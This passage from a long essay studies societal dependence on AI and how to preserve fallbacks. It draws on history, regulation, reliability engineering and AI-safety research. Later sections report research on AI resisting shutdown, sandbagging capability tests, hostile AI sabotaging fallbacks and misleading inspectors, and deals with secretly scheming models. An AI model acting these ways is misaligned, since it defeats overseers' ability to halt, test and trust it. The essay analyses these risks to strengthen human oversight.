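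*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* argues that having industrialised once doesn't guarantee that people could do it again as many times as necessary. The industrial revolution began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why. Roman Italy and Song China had some of the ingredients but didn't industrialise. But people who had lost AI would already know that industry was possible and roughly what a power station looks like, which is much of what the first inventors lacked.

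### Britain after the Romans

Britain lost a lot of technology after Roman rule ended in about 410. A fourth-century farmer could buy good pots, made on a wheel at a large pottery many miles away, and even modest buildings might have tiled roofs. Within a few decades, the big potteries had closed, the potter's wheel had gone out of use, and people had almost stopped building in stone and brick. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins argues in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) that the economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came, when parts of Britain already had coins and wheel-made pots.

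He thinks this happened because Britons had come to depend on specialists. A family that buys its pots doesn't learn to make good ones. When the army, the towns and the trade routes that had supported the specialists failed, people had few local skills to fall back on, and it took centuries to rebuild them.

Refined metal helped less than Ord's example of railings might suggest. The historian Robin Fleming has described how large-scale iron smelting mostly stopped and smiths worked with Roman scrap. The scrap supplied people with knives and tools for a while, but it was limited and gave them less reason to smelt new iron.

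People didn't learn how to build from the Roman ruins, either. A speaker quoted in Long Now's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* says that aqueducts and senate buildings "are worthless without a society around them". When the nobleman Benedict Biscop founded a monastery at Wearmouth in 674, in a region with plenty of Roman stonework, he sent to Gaul for masons. Bede, who grew up in the monastery, wrote that Biscop also had to send there for glassmakers because Britain had none. Potters in England didn't use a fast wheel again until the ninth century.

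Fifth-century Britain is an imperfect guide to life after AI. Its potters may have lost their skills only after they lost their customers, whereas people who had lost AI would still badly want electricity and clean water. Britons at the time also had no printed books and little scientific theory. Historians disagree about how much ordinary people suffered, since a farmer who no longer paid Roman taxes may have eaten at least as well as before.

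Britain was better off than a modern country would be in two other ways. Most Britons were farmers who could feed themselves without pots or tiles, whereas only about 1 per cent of British workers now farm. Britain could also get skilled workers from abroad, as Benedict Biscop did when he hired masons from Gaul. If an AI that served the whole world stopped, every country might lack the same skills at once and have nowhere to hire from.

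Two other cases trouble Rodriguez. The people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, as the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described in 1912. Europeans largely stopped making Roman-style concrete, and she says they didn't recover it until 1824. That date is too late, since the engineer John Smeaton used a mortar that set under water for his lighthouse in the 1750s. But the gap was still very long, even though finished examples such as the Pantheon in Rome remained in plain view. She thinks books make the modern world different, but admits that they don't convey tacit knowledge well.

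### What changes when AI is the thing lost

If AI merely stopped, buildings, roads, soil and climate could be in good condition immediately afterwards, and nearly everyone would be alive to start work. A nuclear war, by contrast, destroys cities and may ruin several harvests. By Henrich's reasoning about skills, having far more learners than after such a war would also help.

But a larger population would also use up existing supplies faster. If a plague left only 80 million survivors out of eight billion people, there would be 100 times as many tins of food, tyres and tonnes of scrap per person as there are today. Eight billion people who had lost only their AI would have many more workers but no such surplus, so they would need to restart production much sooner.

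They might also not understand what they were trying to restart. Growiec and Prettner expect technological progress to become unintelligible to people in a world that AI runs. A much simpler program produced an early example in 1996, when Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip that could tell two musical tones apart. The circuit worked, but it failed when he disabled a few cells that had no connection to the rest. It also worked less well on another part of the same chip. It seemed to rely on physical quirks of the piece of silicon it had evolved on, so a perfect copy of the design might not have worked on another chip.

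People can sometimes copy a design they don't understand. In 2006, NASA launched a small antenna that an evolutionary program had designed. It looks like a bent paper clip, and a human engineer would have been unlikely to think of it, but anyone with wire and the measurements could make another. Survivors could likewise copy an AI's pumps, valves and perhaps some of its drugs. They would have much less success with a chip whose important parts they couldn't see, or with an alloy that needed a furnace only the AI knew how to control.

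Even if the AI's records explained everything, they might be useless without a working computer. In 1986, the BBC marked the 900th anniversary of the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England, with a new survey stored on laser discs. By 2002, the original book was still legible, but hardly any machines could read the discs, and specialists had to write software that imitated the computer the discs were made for.

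A script can become unreadable too, if only a few people know it. In Greece before about 1200 BC, palace scribes kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. When the palaces burned, the scribes' jobs disappeared, and Greeks apparently didn't write again for about 400 years. The fires baked and preserved some of the tablets, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952. Most of the tablets list things such as sheep, oil and chariot parts. Records that an AI kept for its own use might be equally unhelpful to people trying to learn how to make things.

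Ordinary libraries would be more useful, because their older books describe technology that people have built and run. A library that stopped collecting in 2020 would be a good guide to rebuilding the technology of 2020, if its books had been kept. Its books would also cover how to build AI, although a guard left behind by a departed AI might forbid people from doing so.

### Stepping down

People would probably fall back on simpler technology, though not necessarily that of the Stone Age. A reader of Watson's *W-Risk and the Technological Wavefront* describes this as a society "stepping down in complexity". For example, people who couldn't repair an AI-designed waterworks would try to build an older kind.

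| Need | With modern industry but no AI | With much simpler industry |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | Electric pumps and measured doses of chlorine | Slow sand filters, which a London company introduced in 1829 |
| Electricity | A grid whose operators use telephones, as in 1930s Britain | A small local generator, as in Godalming in 1881 |
| Fertiliser | Ammonia factories, the first of which opened in 1913 | Manure, wood ash and crushed bones |
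| Treating infections | Penicillin brewed in tanks, as in the 1940s | Soap, clean water, and sugar and salt for dehydration |

None of these requires a computer. Much of London's water still passes through slow sand filters, a simpler technology that was never abandoned. Rodriguez also argues convincingly that many low-tech health measures would survive because people would still know about germs. A doctor in 1800 could have washed his hands between patients, but he didn't know that this would prevent infection.

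However, the simpler versions usually do less. Going from ammonia back to manure would be especially painful, because crops grown with synthetic nitrogen feed very roughly half the world. Rodriguez estimates that with the methods of Britain's agricultural revolution, one farm worker could support five other people. About a sixth of people would then have to farm, leaving fewer to make transformers. A country with too few engineers to keep its ammonia factories open might have to move some of those engineers into farming, which would make the shortage worse.

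A country would settle at the highest level of technology at which it could both repair and replace its machines. By the standard that Sienicki and Sienicki suggest, it might count as recovered even if it never regained today's technology. A country with the industry of 1955 could have vaccines, jet aircraft and universities, and it could keep improving. Losing newer drugs would be terrible for people whose lives depended on them, but civilisation would survive.

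### How long the AI had been running

The earlier the AI stopped, the easier it would be for people to fall back on simpler, pre-AI technology. The table assumes that people start work at 22 and retire at 62, that nobody has done the job without AI since the takeover, and that the country scraps 5 per cent of its remaining pre-AI equipment each year.

| Years of relying on AI | Staff who have done the job without it | Age of the youngest person who has | Pre-AI equipment left |
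|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 27 | 77% |
| 20 | 50% | 42 | 36% |
| 40 | None | 62 | 13% |
| 60 | None | 82 | 5% |
| 80 | None | 102 | 2% |

After five years, a country could return most of its old staff to most of their old machines. After twenty, it would still have plenty of experienced people but not enough equipment they were familiar with. After forty, it would have to bring back retirees who were out of practice.

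A few veterans would be much better than none. Suppose 20 retired engineers could still teach, and each trained ten apprentices in two years. If those 200 apprentices then each trained ten more, the country would have 2,000 more engineers after four years. With no veterans left, the first group would have to learn from books and their own mistakes, perhaps for a decade, while the transformers wore out. The most dangerous change would therefore probably come about 40 to 70 years after people began to depend on AI, when the last of those who had worked without it died.

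The dates would shift if AI transformed the economy faster. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year, which Growiec and Prettner consider plausible, becomes almost 14 times as large in ten years. The old equipment would then be a tiny part of the total, and companies might scrap it early to make room. But if they kept it, it could still provide something like the old standard of living, even if people had come to see that as poor.

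A long period with AI could also make recovery easier. A helpful AI might use the time to build sturdier machines, fill warehouses with spare parts and teach people engineering for pleasure, much as people still learn to sail. A country with a million hobby engineers would recover far better than the table suggests, although they might not have learned some of the necessary skills, such as high-voltage switching.

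In Stock's story, the AI serves people for 100 years before it switches itself off. On the table's assumptions, after only 70 years the youngest person who had ever done the AI's job would be 92.

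## What would limit the damage

A country could keep some people in practice while the AI still does the job well, so that it wouldn't have to search for elderly engineers if the AI left. Airlines, nuclear plants and grid operators already prepare for ordinary machines to fail, and between them they have tried most of the measures that would help.

### Practising without the AI

Rehearsals remove dependence, the third condition in the chain. On a fixed date, the operator puts the AI on standby and people run the service. A control room that did this one day a month, or 12 days a year, would give up about 3 per cent of what the AI saves it annually. If five crews shared the three shifts on those days, each crew would work by hand about seven times a year. Employing the five crews would cost more than the lost savings.

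Grid operators and hospitals already rehearse some failures. Under North American reliability standards, a control centre must have a backup and run it for at least two hours in a yearly test. Under a 2017 European regulation, power stations that offer black starts, which means restarting without power from the grid, must prove at least every three years that they can do so. American hospitals must exercise their emergency plans twice a year. But these rules mostly prepare people to lose a building or a power supply. A backup control room usually runs the same software as the main one, so its staff could pass the test every year without ever scheduling a power station by hand.

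Nuclear power has unusually strict rules for keeping individual operators in practice. To keep an active licence in the United States, a reactor operator has to work at least seven eight-hour shifts, or five twelve-hour ones, every quarter. Operators also take a practical test each year, and crews at many plants train for about one week in every five or six. If a country had a similar rule for a grid run by AI, only shifts worked without the AI should count.

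An institution can also bring back a skill if it notices the loss soon enough. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in 1998 and started again in 2015, partly because officers worried that an enemy might disable GPS. Seventeen years is less than a full career, so the Navy still had people who had learned the method.

### Controls that people can reach

Skilled staff can take over from failed automation only if the equipment has manual controls. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The hackers had also sabotaged equipment that linked the control rooms to the substations, so the companies operated with less automation for weeks. In 2019, the US Congress ordered a two-year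 pilot programme on protecting the grid with simpler controls, including manual ones.

Manual controls reduce dependence on AI and make rebuilding easier, because people can usually repair equipment they can operate. They cost little to include in a new waterworks but a lot to add to an old one, where workers may have to dig up pipes to fit them.

A fallback can be much smaller than the system it replaces. American air traffic authorities are switching off many of the radio beacons that pilots used before GPS, but plan to keep about 590 out of roughly 900. The remaining beacons couldn't support normal traffic, but an aircraft that lost GPS should be able to use them to reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles and land safely. A waterworks could similarly keep enough hand-operated pumps to supply water for drinking and cooking, but not for less essential uses such as car washes.

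### Other suppliers and smaller models

Using several AI suppliers breaks the first link, the loss of AI, as long as they don't all fail together. The Space Shuttle had four main computers running the same software, and a fifth running a program that a different company had written. In 135 missions, the fifth never had to take over, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

Programs written by separate teams can share mistakes, as AI models from different companies do. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same tests far more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone.

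A country could also keep simpler AI models on its own hardware. In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run on a single data-centre chip, and many companies already run such models themselves. If a hospital could buy a suitable machine for £30,000, equipping 1,000 hospitals would cost £30 million. These models could keep running if a superintelligent AI left or a distant data centre crashed. But their training wouldn't cover equipment installed later, so somebody would have to update and test them. People would also need spare chips, since they probably couldn't make new ones.

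### Archives that need no computer

Archives are mainly useful at the fourth link, rebuilding. Since 1975, Germany has stored microfilm in steel barrels in a disused mine near Freiburg. The collection has more than a billion images that anyone with a light and a strong lens can read. However, it consists of historical documents, such as treaties and the plans of Cologne Cathedral, and would be little help to someone repairing a chlorine pump.

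GitHub's Arctic Code Vault, which opened in a mine on Svalbard in 2020, contains a great deal of useful software, but mostly as tiny patterns of dots that people would need a scanner and a working computer to decode. The Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization, a collection of books in San Francisco chosen to help people rebuild, would be more useful after a loss of AI.

A single utility could do much of this cheaply. Printing 50,000 pages of manuals and diagrams at 5p a page would cost £2,500. The main expense would be keeping them up to date, because a diagram is dangerous if the AI has since moved the pipes. New staff should try to run the plant from the printed manual, which would show what its writers had left out.

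### What the law required by late 2026

The European Union's strictest resilience rules are for finance. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (Regulation 2022/2554), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and insurers to test their plans for computer failures at least once a year. If an outside supplier supports an important function, they must also have a plan for leaving that supplier without disrupting the business. These rules cover AI as they do other software. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 technology suppliers that they would oversee directly. They included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly makes AI models. A bank can satisfy the rule on leaving a supplier by planning to move to another one, so it could comply and still be unable to work without AI.

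The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. *AI Act* (European Parliament, 2026), a notice about the June vote, presents the changes as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo disagrees that much was simplified, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and arguing that Brussels only gained time. She objects that the Act demands too much, so she isn't asking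 for stricter rules on fallbacks.

The most detailed official advice is a voluntary guide, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other US and foreign agencies. "Operational technology" means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The agencies warn that staff may lose the manual skills they would need if the AI failed. They advise operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, plan how to bypass or replace an AI, and ask suppliers whether their products work without a constant internet connection. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) recommends the guide to hospitals that use AI to control energy, ventilation and life-safety systems.

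Montana came close to making something similar compulsory. A draft of the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a policy that included a fallback. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that legislators removed the shutdown requirement. The final law, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only that operators write a reasonable risk management policy, which they can do after the AI is in use.

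California's SB 1011 would require electricity and gas companies to let qualified staff override automated decisions (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026). The State Assembly held up an earlier bill on AI in infrastructure by the same senator, Jerry McNerney, in 2025, according to E&E News' *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. SB 1011 went to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

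None of these laws requires a power or water company to prove that it could keep supplying people without AI. A regulator could add this test to the yearly exercises that grid operators already run, which would probably achieve more than another policy document.

### Being able to switch it off

A society that can manage without AI can also afford to shut it down. A government that suspects an AI of being dangerous has to weigh that danger against the damage from a shutdown. In the simplest case, shutting it down is worthwhile if

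p × H > D

where p is the chance that the AI is dangerous, H is the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and D is the damage the shutdown would do. Suppose that H is £10 trillion. If a shutdown would cause weeks of blackouts and cost £500 billion, the government should act only if p is above 5 per cent. If rehearsed fallbacks cut the damage to £5 billion, it should act at anything above 0.05 per cent. It could respond to much weaker evidence, and a false alarm would be an expensive nuisance instead of a disaster.

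Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra copies of an AI can keep a service running, but can also make a dangerous process harder to stop, because people have to find and disable every copy. A second data centre running the same AI is useful after a fire, but not if the AI itself is the danger. A simple scheduler or a trained crew is a useful fallback in both cases.

An AI that expects people to halt it may try to avoid being shut down. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses a mathematical model of bargaining to study what happens if people halt any AI they find to be highly capable. Every capable AI then has a reason to look weaker than it is, even one that shares human goals, as long as it expects to gain more by continuing to run than it loses by hiding its abilities. Tests would stop showing how capable an AI is. Mohseni therefore advises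 against deciding whether to halt an AI based on capability alone. Shutdowns on a fixed schedule would avoid part of the problem, since an AI couldn't escape them by doing badly on a test.

### Would the fallbacks work?

Fallbacks are expensive, and a company that pays for one can lose business to a rival that doesn't. They can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a fallback has a chance r of breaking each year, and people test and repair it every T years, the share of the time that it is secretly broken is roughly

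r × T / 2

If a fallback has a 10 per cent chance of breaking each year, it is out of order about 0.4 per cent of the time when people test it monthly and about 5 per cent when they test it yearly. After twenty years without a test, it has only a 12 per cent chance of still working. Testing one fallback is therefore often a better use of money than buying a second and neglecting both.

The formula assumes that a test reveals every fault. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital had backup generators on its thirteenth floor, but the pumps that supplied their fuel were in the basement, which flooded. Running the generators on a dry day wouldn't have revealed this problem. People carried fuel up the stairs by hand, and the hospital eventually had to evacuate its patients.

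A hostile AI is a more serious problem because it could disable the fallbacks before it stopped working, most easily if it also maintained them. It could put errors in the manuals or tell inspectors that everything was fine. People can make this harder by testing the equipment themselves and keeping books printed before the AI arrived. The Ukrainian engineers coped with human attackers, but a superintelligence would probably have anticipated that they would restore power by hand at the substations.

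That is a strong reason not to treat fallbacks as a defence against an AI that wants people dead. The objection is much weaker if the AI has crashed, gone on strike or left for space, because it may then have no interest in whether people cope. Fallbacks would even make Stock's century-long plot less attractive to a hostile AI, since going silent would work as an attack only if people couldn't cope without it.

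### Giving an AI something to lose

All these measures prepare people for the loss of AI. Some legal scholars and AI safety researchers also want to make the loss less likely by giving AIs a reason to keep cooperating.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that present law pushes people and advanced AIs towards conflict. AI companies own their systems and have good reason to shut down or retrain any with the wrong goals, which gives those systems good reason to resist. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by striking first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

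"AI Rights for Human Safety", by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Salib and Goldstein don't think a peace treaty between people and AIs would work, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, nobody would be left to sue. Instead, people and AIs would make many small trades, such as computing power for a cancer drug. Each trade would be easy to enforce, and an AI that attacked people would lose all future trades with them.

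War is also wasteful. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning what was left. Each side could therefore expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than that.

Letting AIs own property would also make a strike costly for them, because an AI saving for a larger data centre would lose income if it refused to run the power grid. However, it could use its savings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely and any general right to privacy, and would fine them heavily for trying to gain dangerous power.

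People could give AIs rights and still keep an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that due process could settle when people may use it, much as courts already settle conflicts between human rights. But due process may be too slow for an emergency on a power grid, which can be over in minutes.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals with AIs that are secretly misaligned but have less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect a more capable model, perhaps with quite different goals, to replace it soon, so a modest payment from people may be the best it can hope for. In return, it might reveal how it had been misbehaving, stop sabotaging safety research, or point out security flaws.

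The AI would need a reason to believe that people would pay. AI companies often test models with invented situations, so a real offer could look like another test. Under the proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees had to look after the AI's interests, and the AI would mainly have to trust them instead of the company. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds an "honesty string", a phrase a company would promise to use only when telling an AI the truth. A record of keeping small promises would help too.

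An AI that doubts people will keep their promise will want a larger offer. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that they will, they have to offer about four times as much to make the deal as attractive as one it fully trusts. But an extremely generous offer may look like a trick.

People have at least as much reason to doubt the AI as it has to doubt them. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon. It also points out that a company may lack the authority to promise what the AI wants, such as a share of resources in the distant future. A government could promise more, although a later government might break the promise.

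A country worried about losing its AI could ask it to prepare people to take over. While still running a service, the AI could write manuals, design a simple backup controller and train the staff. This would be a good deal because operators could check the work within weeks by switching the AI off and trying to run the service themselves. They would have no similar way to check a promise by the AI to give a year's notice before leaving.

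### When the AI needs nothing

The case for trade is weakest for a superintelligence. Mohseni's model shows why. If an AI doesn't care about people, it will agree to leave them better off than they were before AI only if

(1 − θ) + γ > x

- θ is the share of its full output that the AI could produce without people.
- γ is the share of that output that people could make it lose if talks broke down.
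- x is the share of all resources that people need to live as well as they did before AI.

Suppose that people need 10 per cent of resources. If the AI could produce only 60 per cent of its output without them, they have plenty to bargain with. If it could produce 97 per cent and they could destroy another 2 per cent, the AI would accept no bargain that gives them more than 5 per cent, which is too little. Even when the AI would accept a bargain that gives people enough, they might not get it. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would give people just enough to keep them working, or whatever they could get without a deal if that was more.

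Salib and Goldstein agree that trade would fail with an arbitrarily powerful AI, but expect the incentives to trade to last a long time, partly because of comparative advantage. People could also keep conflict harmful to the AI with an off-switch that worked only some of the time, or with a device that could cripple the world's production of advanced chips. But the threat would have to grow with the AI. Destroying £1 trillion of chip factories would be a terrible loss to an AI with £2 trillion of assets, but a loss of only 0.1% to one with £1,000 trillion.

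*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and the AI can buy it or steal it. It buys the zinc if people's threat to punish theft is credible. If punishing the AI would hurt people more than losing the zinc, the threat isn't credible and the AI steals.

*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful. It proposes a social contract that gives AIs legal ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers they need. The paper argues that a superintelligence would have reason to keep to this contract, partly because it would protect AIs from each other. That gives AIs a good reason to want some contract, but they could write one that left people out.

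A court would need some way to make a superintelligence keep its promises. Mohseni argues that enforcement would have to come from either another AI, which would itself need to care about people, or a constraint built into the superintelligence, which is a form of alignment. He therefore wants people to make binding arrangements while they can still halt the move to more powerful AI.

Fallbacks would help in those negotiations. In Mohseni's model, people who would lose less if talks failed get terms that are better, or at least no worse. A country that could run its own waterworks could refuse a bad offer. It should also ask for the manuals and the backup controller at the start, because an AI that later broke its promises might not bother to take them back.
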